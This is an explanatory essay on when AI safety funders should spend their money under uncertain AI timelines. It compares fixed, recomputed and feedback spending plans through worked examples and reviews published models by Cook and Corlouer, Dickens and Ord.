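# Fixed Schedules, Feedback Policies and the Value of Waiting When AI Timelines Are Uncertain

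## Planning safety work against an unknown arrival date

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, for example by pursuing goals their developers never intended. Much of this work has a deadline, but nobody knows when it is. A method for controlling a very capable system is most valuable if it exists before the system does. The same is true of laws, trained staff and working relationships with AI companies, which all take time to build. People who fund or do this work therefore have to decide how quickly to use their limited money and time, knowing that their estimate of the deadline will change.

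The *arrival date* is when AI becomes powerful enough that safety preparation must already be in place. Forecasters tie it to different milestones. Some ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and others ask about something narrower, such as AI that can replace a company's programmers. As a result, people who seem to disagree about timing are sometimes forecasting different things.

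A *timeline* is one person's probability distribution over the arrival date. In conversation people usually quote only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. A planner needs the whole distribution, because two people with a median of 2032 can assign very different probabilities to arrival next year.

The *hazard rate* is the chance that arrival falls in the next short period, given that it has not come yet. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how an AI lab should divide its computing power, defines the hazard of a catastrophe the same way, as a probability per month conditional on no catastrophe so far. If someone gives a one-third chance each to arrival in 2028, 2029 and 2030, their hazard is one third in 2028, one half in 2029 if arrival has not come by then, and certainty in 2030 if it still has not come.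 The danger in the coming year rises even though no evidence has come in and the person has not changed their mind.

A *signal* is any evidence about the arrival date other than the fact that AI has not yet arrived. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, received several signals in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. (An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change. In November the forecasts moved sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in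 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given only even odds that this milestone would be reached before 2029.

The biggest cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how fast AI progress was running at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. By mid-November, anyone who had drawn up a budget from the August forecasts was relying on predictions the forecasters no longer believed.

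The last piece is the *reserve*, the money or other resources kept for later. In AI safety, unusually, much of the reserve consists of stakes in AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, lists employees of the leading AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the funders, and suspects that other large donors have also bet heavily on AI. Events that change the timeline may therefore also change the size of the reserve.

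### Three kinds of plan

A *fixed schedule*, which control engineers call "open-loop", is a spending path that depends only on the calendar date. The planner chooses it at the start and follows it until AI arrives. OpenAI came close to one in 2023 when, as Gan recounts, it pledged to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to research on aligning superintelligent AI. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, computed full schedules of this sort for a single funder with a given stock of money and a given timeline. A fixed schedule can rise or fall over the years, and a good one already allows for every date at which AI might arrive, but it does not respond to signals.

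With a *recomputed schedule*, the planner assumes that no more news will come, but makes a new schedule whenever it does. The lecture notes *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009) call this method "open-loop feedback control". At each stage, the planner works out what the evidence so far implies, finds the best schedule for all the remaining stages, carries out only the first step, and observes what happens.

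A *feedback policy* is a rule for how much to spend in every possible state of resources and beliefs. The planner chooses the rule knowing that new information will arrive. A foundation might decide to spend a tenth of its endowment each year while its median forecast for AI's arrival is more than ten years away, and a third once the median is less than four years away. It would choose these numbers by evaluating how the whole rule performs across all the ways its forecasts might change.

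A recomputed schedule and a feedback policy are easy to confuse because both change when the forecast changes. They differ in what the planner does before the forecast changes. A planner who recomputes acts as though the current timeline were final, and does the same with each new timeline. A planner with a feedback policy sets today's spending with future adjustments already in mind. Engineers' terminology adds to the confusion. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, reserve "closed-loop" for control that anticipates future measurements and use "feedback" for control that only reacts to past ones, so their "feedback" covers the recomputed schedule.

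### A three-stage example

A small example shows how much each kind of plan is worth. A funder has a budget of 1 to spend over three stages. Spending x in a stage yields √x of safety work, so four times the money buys twice the work. AI arrives at the end of either stage two or stage three, with equal probability, and the funder learns which just after stage one. Savings earn no interest, and money left over at arrival is worthless. The funder wants to maximize the expected total work done before arrival.

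Start with the fixed schedule, under which the funder makes no use of the news. Call the three amounts a, b and c. Work in the first two stages always counts. Work in stage three counts only if AI comes late, which happens half the time, so the expected total is

√a + √b + ½√c, with a + b + c = 1.

Under the best schedule, the last bit of money must bring the same expected gain in every stage, or the funder could do better by moving money between stages. So a equals b, and √c is half of √a, which makes c a quarter of a. The amounts are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 (44.4, 44.4 and 11.1 percent). The funder has done 1.333 units of work if AI comes early and 1.667 if it comes late, for an average of 1.500.

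The passage of time alone would not change this schedule. A funder who reached stage two without any news and recalculated would split the remaining 55.6 percent into 44.4 and 11.1, as before, because the original calculation already allowed for the possibility that AI would not have arrived by then. Recalculating is useful only when the funder receives a new signal.

If the funder recomputes the schedule using the news, the first stage still gets 44.4 percent of the budget, because the funder chose that amount as if no news were coming. This leaves 55.6 percent. If the news is that AI comes early, all of the remainder goes into stage two, including the 11.1 percent that would otherwise have been spent too late to matter, and the total rises from 1.333 to 1.412. If AI comes late, the funder splits the remainder evenly, with 27.8 percent for each of the two remaining stages, and the total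 rises from 1.667 to 1.721. The average total is 1.5664.

For the feedback policy, work backwards. Suppose the funder enters stage two with an amount m left and knows the date. If AI comes early, m yields √m. If it comes late, two equal halves yield 2√(m/2), which is about 1.414√m. On average the money kept is worth 1.207√m. The funder therefore picks the first-stage amount a to make

√a + 1.207√(1 − a)

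as large as possible, and the answer is 40.7 percent. The average total is 1.5675.

| Plan | Stage one | Rest, if AI comes after stage two | Rest, if AI comes after stage three | Expected work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed schedule | 44.4% | 44.4% (11.1% never used) | 44.4%, then 11.1% | 1.5000 |
| Recomputed schedule | 44.4% | 55.6% | 27.8%, then 27.8% | 1.5664 |
| Feedback policy | 40.7% | 59.3% | 29.7%, then 29.7% | 1.5675 |

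The feedback policy starts lower because money kept for later is worth more to someone who will know how to use it. Without news, the best split of the leftover money has an expected yield of 1.118√m; with news the figure is 1.207√m, about 8 percent more. So the funder keeps a little extra back. (This direction depends on the square root. If returns to spending fell off much more sharply, the prospect of the same news would push first-stage spending up.)

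The feedback policy yields 0.0675 more units of work than the fixed schedule. Recomputing alone accounts for 0.0664 of that, or about 98 percent, and planning for the news accounts for the rest. A funder who knew the date before stage one would average 1.5731, only a little more than a planner can get from news that arrives one stage late.

The 98 percent is so high because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. The recomputing funder's only mistake is spending 44.4 percent in stage one, when 40.7 would have been best. Near the best amount, spending slightly more in stage one gains almost exactly as much work there as it loses later. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so half the error loses about a quarter as much. Here, an error of under 4 percentage points loses 0.0011 units of work. Larger errors also lose little work, provided the funder then responds to the news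 in the best possible way. The funder averages 1.558 with a first stage of 30 percent and 1.561 with 50 percent. Even a first stage of 60 percent gives 1.538, comfortably above the best average for a funder who never reacts.

Ignoring the news, by contrast, causes large errors. It leaves money unspent in one case and makes spending lopsided in the other. Reacting to the news also helps only if the funder can still move the money. If the funder had signed binding grants for all three stages at the outset, the news could not improve the score, which would be back at 1.500.

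### How far the example carries

The 98 percent figure is specific to this example, though some of the reasons for it apply more widely. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control*, a set of lecture notes from 2009, states a theorem that recomputing never does worse, on average, than the best fixed schedule, provided that the planner uses the full probability distribution each time. This guarantee is modest, and the notes play it down, because the best fixed schedule is often very bad when the world is noisy.

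The proviso matters in practice because re-solving from a single best guess carries no such guarantee. According to the same notes, a planner who does so can end up worse off than one who never re-solves. The three-stage example gives a rough sense of how much planning for a single date lowers the score. A funder who gets no news and plans for arrival after stage two spends half the budget in each of the first two stages and scores 1.414. One who plans for arrival after stage three spends a third in each stage and averages 1.443. The fixed schedule that accounts for both dates scores 1.500. The theorem does not cover a foundation that recomputes its budget around each new median.

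Theory also suggests that re-solving works well when surprises are small. *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) proves that repeatedly solving for a plan that ignores randomness, each time from the current state, comes very near the best possible policy. The gap shrinks with the fourth power of the size of the random disturbances, so halving the disturbances cuts it about sixteenfold. This result may not apply to AI timelines, because a forecast shift of a year or more in one quarter is not a small disturbance when the whole expected wait is only a few years.

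The source of the information matters more. In the three-stage example, the information arrives whatever the funder does. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a planner whose information depends on its own moves. The planner makes two moves to steer a quantity towards zero, and the effect of each move is scaled by an unknown multiplier. It is penalized for both the distance from zero and the effort spent. They ran each method 10,000 times in each of seven versions of the problem. In six of them, recomputing gave a penalty within 5 percent of that of the best policy they could find, which fits the lesson above.

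Recomputing failed badly in the remaining version, where the planner's best guess of the multiplier was zero, so a push was as likely to move the quantity the wrong way as the right way. A recomputing planner therefore doesn't push. But the multiplier can be observed only by pushing, so the planner learns nothing and does nothing on the second move either. The average cost was 24.10. The best policy was to push anyway, accepting the immediate risk in order to learn the multiplier and use it. This brought the average cost down to 17.60, a gain that recomputing missed entirely. If the important facts about AI risk come mostly from doing safety work, funders are closer to this case than to the three-stage example.

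Reacting to new information can also bring very little benefit. In Gan's simulations, the uncertainty is about how well safety research works, not the arrival date. A regulator who commits a lab in advance to a constant division of its computing power does only a little worse than one who learns how well the research works before choosing. The exception is safety work that also makes AI more capable. Learning about that side effect changes which divisions are feasible, and committing early then puts the regulator at a greater disadvantage.

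The choice among the three kinds of plan depends on how much new information about timelines is coming, how far it should shift spending, whether it will arrive without effort to get it, and whether there will still be money to move when it does. People who work on AI safety make different guesses about these and hold roughly three positions. Some would take today's timeline seriously, solve for the best schedule as Cook and Corlouer did, and solve again when the forecast changes. Others would hold back because of what Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, called nearsightedness: a distant threat is hard to see clearly, and the same effort aimed later, with a clearer view, can do more good. Others would spend early because they think the chance to affect a near arrival exists only now. Jurkovic (2026) takes this view in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*,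 arguing that most nontechnical people in AI safety should probably switch to work that could produce results within six to twelve months.

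## The case for a planned schedule, recomputed when forecasts change

A mathematical result supports solving for the best schedule today, following it, and solving again when the forecast changes. In the three-stage example, the passage of time alone did not change the best schedule. The same is true for any timeline, because a schedule runs only while AI has not arrived.

This example reuses the timeline that gives a one-third chance each to arrival in 2028, 2029 and 2030, along with the square-root returns and the funder's goal from the three-stage example. It assumes that AI arrives at the end of the year. Work done in 2028 always counts, work done in 2029 counts with probability two thirds, and work done in 2030 counts with probability one third. The best split of the budget is 64.3 percent in 2028, 28.6 percent in 2029 and 7.1 percent in 2030.

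Now suppose the AI has not arrived by the end of 2028. The best plan for the remaining 35.7 percent of the budget is the same as before, even though the hazard rate is now higher: 28.6 percent of the original budget in 2029 and 7.1 percent in 2030. The weights on those years have risen from ⅔ and ⅓ to 1 and ½, but their ratio is still two to one.

The general argument is short. Let f(t) be the probability density of arrival at date t, F(t) the probability that AI has arrived by t, and Q(t) the chance of a good outcome if AI arrives at t, given everything the funder has done by then. At the outset the funder maximizes

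∫₀^∞ f(t) Q(t) dt.

At a later date s, with no arrival yet, the dates before s have dropped out. Bayes' rule divides the probability of every later date by 1 − F(s), the chance of getting this far. The funder now maximizes

[1 / (1 − F(s))] × ∫ₛ^∞ f(t) Q(t) dt.

The factor in front is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. The integral is the tail of the original one. If another continuation gave a larger tail, the funder could have included it in the original plan and scored higher, so the original plan would not have been the best.

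Economists have long used this result in other settings. In *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981) studied how fast a country should use up a natural resource when someone will invent a substitute, such as nuclear fusion, at an unknown date. Their planner solves the problem once and follows the solution until the invention arrives, because the problem remaining at any later date is the original one divided by the probability of no invention so far, with discounting restarted. Dasgupta and Stiglitz also proved that no single date can replace the whole distribution, and warned that planning around the average date could cause large errors.

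The result holds even if the planner is unsure what the hazard rate is. Suppose a funder thinks AI is equally likely to be on a fast track, with a 30 percent chance of arrival each year, or a slow track, with 5 percent. The median wait is about four and a half years. After three years without arrival, the funder's probability for the fast track has dropped from 50 to 29 percent, and the median remaining wait has grown to almost eight years. The original schedule for year four onwards is still the best one, because the original calculation weighted year four by the chance of reaching it without arrival, and most of that chance came from the slow track. Halevy (2005) proved the equivalent in *Diminishing Impatience* for a person who is spending down savings, does not know how frail they are, and learns about it only by staying alive.

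If a funder will only ever observe whether AI has arrived, a feedback policy adds nothing to a fixed schedule. The funder still has a decision to make on a given date only if AI has not arrived by then, so the policy specifies one amount for each date, just as a fixed schedule does.

### When the plan does have to change

The argument works only if the objective averages over possible arrival dates. In *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) added a limit on the probability of a final outcome to a standard planning problem. The plan that was best at the start then stopped being best later. A foundation would have this problem if its board insisted every January that the chance of running out of money before AI arrives stay below 10 percent. That chance changes as years pass without AI arriving, so the plan would have to change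 too. Discounting can cause the same problem. Halevy showed that a planner who updates correctly keeps to the original plan only if the discount rate is constant.

The funder also has to update correctly. If someone assigned a one-third probability to each of 2028, 2029 and 2030, and after a quiet 2028 assigns a third to each of 2029, 2030 and 2031, they have adopted a new timeline. There may be good reasons for the change, but those reasons are signals, which do call for a new schedule.

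Finally, everything else has to go as the model predicted. Carpentier and colleagues describe a manager who solves for a plan, takes the first step, and finds that the stock is slightly different from what the model predicted. The manager should then solve again from the actual figure. AI safety had an extreme example in 2022. The effective altruism movement then supplied much of the field's money, and Cook and Corlouer, whose model comes next, put the wealth behind it at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. Their paper came out on 24 October, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

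When a surprise like this comes, the planner recomputes the schedule. The theorem in the 2009 lecture notes shows that this does at least as well on average as the best fixed schedule. If returns are logarithmic, a common assumption, the planner loses nothing by ignoring future news when setting the schedule. Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2011) compared retirees whose risk of death follows a known path with retirees whose risk changes unpredictably and who adjust their spending as they learn about their health. If the overall odds of survival are the same and utility is logarithmic, both groups start out spending at the same rate.

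The three-stage example shows why. Suppose spending x yields log x instead of √x, and the funder enters stage two with an amount m. If the funder then learns when AI will arrive, the remaining return is log m if AI comes early and 2 log m if it comes late, apart from a constant, which averages 1.5 log m. Without that news, the expected return is also 1.5 log m, with a different constant. The constants don't affect how much to keep back, so the funder spends 40 percent in stage one either way. With square-root returns, the funder spent 44.4 percent without news and 40.7 percent with it, so the match depends on the shape of the returns. But the logarithm is a reasonable guess at that shape, and for a planner who accepts it, recomputing is exactly as good as the best feedback policy and much easier.

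### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer worked the idea into a model that produces actual budgets. A single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk and wants to maximize the probability that AGI goes well. Their equations leave many constants open for users to choose. With their own best guesses filled in, the stock of money M changes each year by

M′ = rM − x_R − x_I,

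where r is the rate at which unspent money grows, x_R is yearly spending on research and x_I is yearly spending on influence. Research (R) covers technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems. Influence (I) is the degree of control over how AGI gets built, whether through personal connections or through policy. The two stocks follow

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c(t) · x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I.

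(The published appendix has some sign errors and leaves out a reciprocal, which the formulas here correct.)

The small exponents on spending mean steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget raises the year's research output by only 23 percent, and doubling the influence budget raises the influence gained that year by 15 percent. Research loses about 3 percent of its value a year. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, because the AI companies where the funder has contacts may lose their lead. The term I^0.3 is included because having influence makes it easier to gain more, through trust and reputation. The factor c(t) represents competition from others trying to influence the same people. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60 percent as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2 percent as much.

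Research and influence combine into preparedness,

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The constant γ sets how much research matters relative to influence, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 1, research and influence are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls, the scarcer of the two increasingly limits the total. Cook and Corlouer chose 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

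The probability of success if AGI arrives at time t is an S-shaped function of preparedness,

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

Extra preparedness helps little when there is hardly any, a great deal around the midpoint S₀, and little again once success is nearly assured. The constant l sets how steep the middle is. The funder then maximizes

U = ∫₀^∞ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the timeline and d is a discount rate of 2 percent a year, for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. This is an average over arrival dates with constant discounting, so the result about quiet years applies to it. (An optional extension allows for last-minute spending after a warning, but the main results leave it out.)

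To find the best schedule, Cook and Corlouer used optimal control theory, which gives each stock a *shadow price*. This is how much one extra unit of the stock, at that moment, would add to the final probability of success. Call the prices v_M, v_R and v_I. Along the best schedule,

v_M = v_R × (research from one more dollar) = v_I × (influence from one more dollar).

In words, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and the last dollar saved are all worth the same. If they were not, the funder could gain by moving money. Two further conditions say how the prices of money and research change over time:

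v_M′ = −r · v_M

v_R′ = 0.03 · v_R − p(t) · e^(−dt) · ∂Q/∂R.

The marginal value of money falls at the rate money grows, because a dollar held today becomes more than a dollar next year. The marginal value of research depends on the possible arrival dates still ahead. When one of those dates passes, the value drops by what research would have contributed on that date. The 0.03 depreciation rate pushes the value up over time, because research bought later has had less time to go stale. The marginal value of influence follows a similar rule. At the end of the planning period, the funder has no money left, and the marginal values of research and influence are zero.

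Under these conditions, if the price of research stayed constant while money grew at 20 percent a year, research spending would grow by about 29 percent a year (20 divided by 0.7). Spending would grow faster than the money, so the funder would spend a small share now and a large one later. Spending shifts earlier only because the price of research falls, and the price falls fastest when the timeline puts a lot of probability on the next few years.

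### The schedules for 2022

Cook and Corlouer modelled a funder starting with $4 billion, growing at 20 percent a year at first and 8.5 percent eventually. They solved the model for three timelines and three levels of difficulty. In the easy, medium and hard cases, the chance of success if AGI had arrived that same year was 25, 10 and 4 percent. Each cell in the table gives the average share of capital spent per year up to 2030, followed by the gain in the probability of success over spending a constant 2 percent a year on research and 2 percent on influence.

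| Median arrival | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 25%; gain 37.6% | 30%; gain 39.3% | 35%; gain 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18%; gain 18.4% | 12%; gain 14.9% | 6–8%; gain 5.85% |
| 2050 | 15%; gain 11.8% | 10%; gain 12.0% | 5–9%; gain 1.55% |

The spending figures are approximate, and they are given as ranges because the paper is not quite consistent about two of the hard cases. They still clearly show that the best rates, about 5 to 35 percent of capital a year, were above actual spending on AI risk, which was at most 3 percent. In most cases the money went about equally to research and influence.

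The gains are relative, so a 39.3 percent gain would raise a 20 percent chance of success to 27.9 percent. For comparison, Cook and Corlouer found that in the baseline case, 10 percent more starting money raised the probability of success by 4.7 percent, and 50 percent more raised it by 21.8 percent. A 15 percent gain from better timing is therefore about as large as the gain from starting with a third more money.

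Much of that gain was available without a model. Spending only each year's growth, which keeps the capital constant, came within 5 to 15 percent of the best schedule in most cases. In the three-stage example, too, schedules close to the best one did almost as well. Solving the whole problem is most worthwhile when the best plan is to spend very fast, as it is when the problems are hard and the median AI timeline is 2030.

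A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median forecast for AI's arrival is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. Cook and Corlouer explain this by the S-curve. A funder who can reach the steep part should hurry to get there, while one who will be stuck on the flat part whatever happens should spend more steadily. They found only a few cases where someone with short timelines should save in case AI comes late, and these required a low probability of success now and steep gains within reach in a few decades. They also found cases where someone with long timelines should spend quickly in case AI comes early, for instance when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence soon becomes expensive.

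All these percentages date from 2022. In October of that year, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2040. Even the shortest timeline in the table gave only a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, according to several independent methods, forecasts have since moved earlier and the gap between optimists and pessimists has narrowed. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is earlier than anything Cook and Corlouer considered, though the milestone is different. The old schedule would still be right for a funder whose only evidence since 2022 was that AGI had not arrived. Real funders have had much more evidence than that, so on this view they should have recomputed their schedules several times.

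Cook and Corlouer also tried a second model, which gave lower spending rates. In it, the funder has a growing stock of skills, people, trust and similar resources, and can use them up to produce immediate help that soon loses its value. With medians of 2040 and 2050, the best plan used up to about 3 percent of the stock a year, and with a median of 2030 it used 5 to 10 percent. The heaviest use came after the most likely arrival date, because the stock was growing faster than the chance of arrival was falling. This odd recommendation comes partly from the log-normal timeline they fitted, which gives almost no probability to the next few years. They note that a timeline that gave those years some probability would mean spending more at the start.

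A month after publication, Cook looked for spending rates that perform well across many possible worlds. This time nearly every input had a probability distribution instead of a single guess, and investment returns were random, so the funder's capital could shrink. Among plans that spend the same percentage every year, the best rate was 4 to 6 percent. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent after. Cook cautioned that the search used few samples. It also allowed for some spending after a warning, and the best rates would probably have been higher without that spending.

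These figures are a useful check on the 35 percent, which depends on a particular combination of timeline and difficulty. But they come from a search over very simple plans, and the result about quiet years does not apply to those. The best constant rate from 2022 is a compromise between the rates that suit different years. Recomputing it in 2026 will usually give a different rate, even with no news, because the compromise no longer includes the early years.

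### Dickens's models

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, asked the simpler question of whether short timelines mean faster spending at all, and found that they do. In this model, the funder decides how much to spend once a decade, without knowing when AI will arrive or how much research will be needed. With a median arrival date ten years away, the best spending rate was about 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent after that. With a median around 2050, the best rate peaked at 3 percent. With a median a century away, the funder spent nothing for fifty years.

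These rates are far below 35 percent, partly because the models value leftover money differently. Cook and Corlouer treat it as worthless once AGI arrives. In the 2021 model, money left over after a good outcome still does good, so spending has a cost even when only safety matters beforehand. Dickens reports that in an earlier draft, which gave leftover money no value, the share spent each decade was much larger and under some conditions reached 100 percent. How fast to spend therefore depends a lot on what the funder thinks money will be worth after AGI arrives, which can't be learned from forecasts of the arrival date.

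*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, May 2026) proposed a rule for an individual donor. If the donor knew when AI would arrive, they would give the same amount every year until then. Since they don't, they split the budget among the possible dates in proportion to their probabilities and spread each part evenly over the years until its date. Suppose AI arrives after either five or ten years, with equal odds. The donor spreads half the budget over five years, at 10 percent of the total a year, and the other half over ten years, at 5 percent a year. They therefore give 15 percent a year for the first five years and 5 percent a year for the next five. With realistic distributions and a median of seven years, giving starts at around 20 percent a year and then declines.

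*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* advises recalculating before each donation because new information comes in, and adds that, at the least, non-arrival changes the distribution. Under an optimal plan, however, non-arrival alone would not change the amounts, and under this rule it does. After two quiet years the donor has 70 percent of the budget left, and AI will arrive in three or eight years, still with equal odds. Spreading half of the 70 percent over three years and half over eight gives 16.0 percent of the original budget a year. That is up from 15 percent, although the donor has learned only that two years passed in which AI was certain not to arrive.

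This happens because the rule averages two plans, each perfect for one date, instead of maximizing the average result. Finding the plan with the best average result requires an assumption about what a year's giving achieves. Suppose the benefit is the logarithm of the amount given, which also makes equal yearly amounts best when the date is known. Giving in the first five years always counts, and giving in the last five counts half the time. The best plan is then to give 13.3 percent a year for five years, followed by 6.7 percent a year. After two quiet years, 73.3 percent is left, and recomputing the plan still gives 13.3 percent for the next year.

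Recalculating every year makes the difference much larger. The last column of this table shows how much of the budget the donor could lose and, by following the best plan, still do equally well.

| Plan | Each of years 1–5 | Each of years 6–10 | Equivalent loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging rule, calculated once | 15% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Averaging rule, recalculated yearly | 15.0%, 15.3%, 16.0%, 17.3%, 21.3% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
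| Best plan with logarithmic returns | 13.3% | 6.7% | none |

The first calculation is quite good. Its 15 and 5 percent would be exactly right if giving x in a year achieved x^0.37, which is close to the exponent Cook and Corlouer chose for research. But a donor who repeats the calculation each year reaches year six with 15 percent of the budget instead of 25, though nothing has happened to justify the extra spending. Recomputing is safe only when each new schedule maximizes the same objective as the last. A donor who prefers a rule of thumb would do better to keep the first schedule until there is news.

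### One funder among many

Cook and Corlouer's model and the 2021 version of Dickens's model both assume a single planner who controls all the money. Philip Trammell, an economist who has modelled the timing of philanthropy, objected in a comment on Cook and Corlouer's paper that their method suits someone who can allocate the entire AI safety budget and whose choices do not change what others do. A funder with only part of the budget is in a game, where the best choice depends on what other funders do and how they will respond. Such games soon become too hard to solve as the modeller adds detail. Cook replied that funders in this field share a goal, so treating them as one is a close enough approximation, and Trammell conceded that it might be.

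In the earlier example with arrival in 2028, 2029 or 2030, suppose two funders each have half the money, and the first gives everything away in 2028. The best total for 2028 is still 64.3 percent of all the money, and the first funder has supplied 50 percent. The second should add the other 14.3 percent, which is 29 percent of their own budget, and keep the rest for later. Their best first-year rate has fallen by more than half, from 64.3 percent, even though the goal and the timeline are the same. If the first funder were going to give everything in 2030 instead, the second's best first-year rate would rise to 69 percent.

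Two funders who agree about the goal and the timeline can avoid the problem by talking and then following the joint schedule, and it makes no difference who pays for what. Cook's reply works for that case, but it works less well when funders have different timelines or when each hopes the other will cover the early years. It was also more plausible in 2022, when two donors held most of the money, than it is now that the possible funders include employees of several AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation. The rule also doesn't account for a funder's expectations about future giving by others. A reader of *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* commented that they expect others to give more as wealth and awareness of AI grow, and that this strongly affects their own donations.

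Trammell also thought the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. Cook directly answered only one of these criticisms, which concerned the part about spending after a warning. The main results do not use that part.

Cook and Corlouer acknowledged other weaknesses. They considered the biggest to be that the model leaves out safety research that other people would do anyway. If there is a lot of it, they pointed out, the funder's schedule hardly matters. They also assumed that returns to spending stay the same over time, although funders in 2022 were short of good projects and of people to assess them, and early grants might have eased both shortages. In the model, the funder's money grows smoothly, whereas much of the real growth came from new donors with large fortunes. The user sets about 40 inputs, and Cook, who supplied the default values, reported spending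 "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Because the equations have no exact solution, the program may find a schedule that is good but not the best.

They also assumed that spending has no effect on when AGI arrives, although a funder might hope to delay it through policy. Dropping this assumption would change the numbers but not the result about quiet years. At any date s, the spending that affected the odds of reaching s without AGI has already happened, so 1 − F(s) is the same for every plan the funder can still choose.

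The omissions of outside research and other funders are harder to fix, because fixing either one requires forecasting what other people will do. A schedule for the whole field gives a single funder a target for the field's total spending. To turn that into its own budget, the funder has to estimate what everyone else will give each year, and news that changes the timeline forecast will probably change those estimates too.

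## The case for holding resources back

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive but does know what to buy, because research is a single stock and money spent on it always adds something useful. Real funders are less sure what to buy. A team might spend three years on a method for supervising AI systems, only for developers to build a kind of system it doesn't fit. The funder can't get the salaries back, whereas money still in the bank can go to whatever looks best by then. People who favour holding back think this flexibility is worth a lot, because so much about AI risk is still unclear.

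### Nearsightedness

Ord made this argument in a 2014 essay on the timing of labour for the Global Priorities Project. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI. By the end, people might have learned that some other risk was bigger, or that a different part of the AI problem mattered more. Mainstream researchers might have done the work anyway, or policy work might have achieved more. In any of these cases, the person would have wasted some of the decade through bad luck that a later start would have avoided. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

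That figure is a guess, made without a calculation and tied to a particular forecast. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. For a subgroup of leading researchers it was 2050. Those dates were then 25 to 35 years away. If a tenfold difference built up evenly over such a period, research would gain 7 to 10 percent in value for each year of delay. That is a strong reason to wait if AI is three decades away, but a weak one if the hazard rate is 20 percent a year, because the yearly chance of being too late is then at least twice the yearly gain. The gain may not build up evenly. Much of it could come near the end, when researchers can study systems close to the ones they are worried about.

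Even with the long forecast, Ord thought four kinds of work were worth more when done early, including course setting, self-improvement and growth. Course setting means checking whether the whole effort is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation less likely to collapse, brings benefits for longer if done early. Ord also thought an early hour of recruiting people to the cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

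The last exception is serial depth. Some research may have to happen in sequence, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, in which case adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this exception. The business examples Ord knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and starting early also risks spending years on the wrong problem.

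Ord therefore wanted people to postpone committing to a specific solution. Money, political influence and committed supporters keep most of their value if the problem turns out to look different, so building them up early is fairly safe. Ord also accepted some early technical research, for indirect reasons. It can show whether a risk is real, make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, or keep a movement from staying abstract for so long that it struggles to raise money or keep its members.

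Ord expected the best career advice to change over the following decades, from building the movement and setting its course, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. Someone who now expects advanced AI within a year or two is already at the last stage, so for them Ord's essay supports spending resources rather than holding them back.

### What it costs to commit

Economists had studied a similar problem since the 1970s. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published papers on decisions such as whether to develop wild land. They showed that the usual test, going ahead if expected benefits exceed expected costs, leads planners to approve too many projects when development is permanent and they will know more later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted to being one of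 the "generations of benefit/cost analysts" who had replaced uncertain future benefits with their average.

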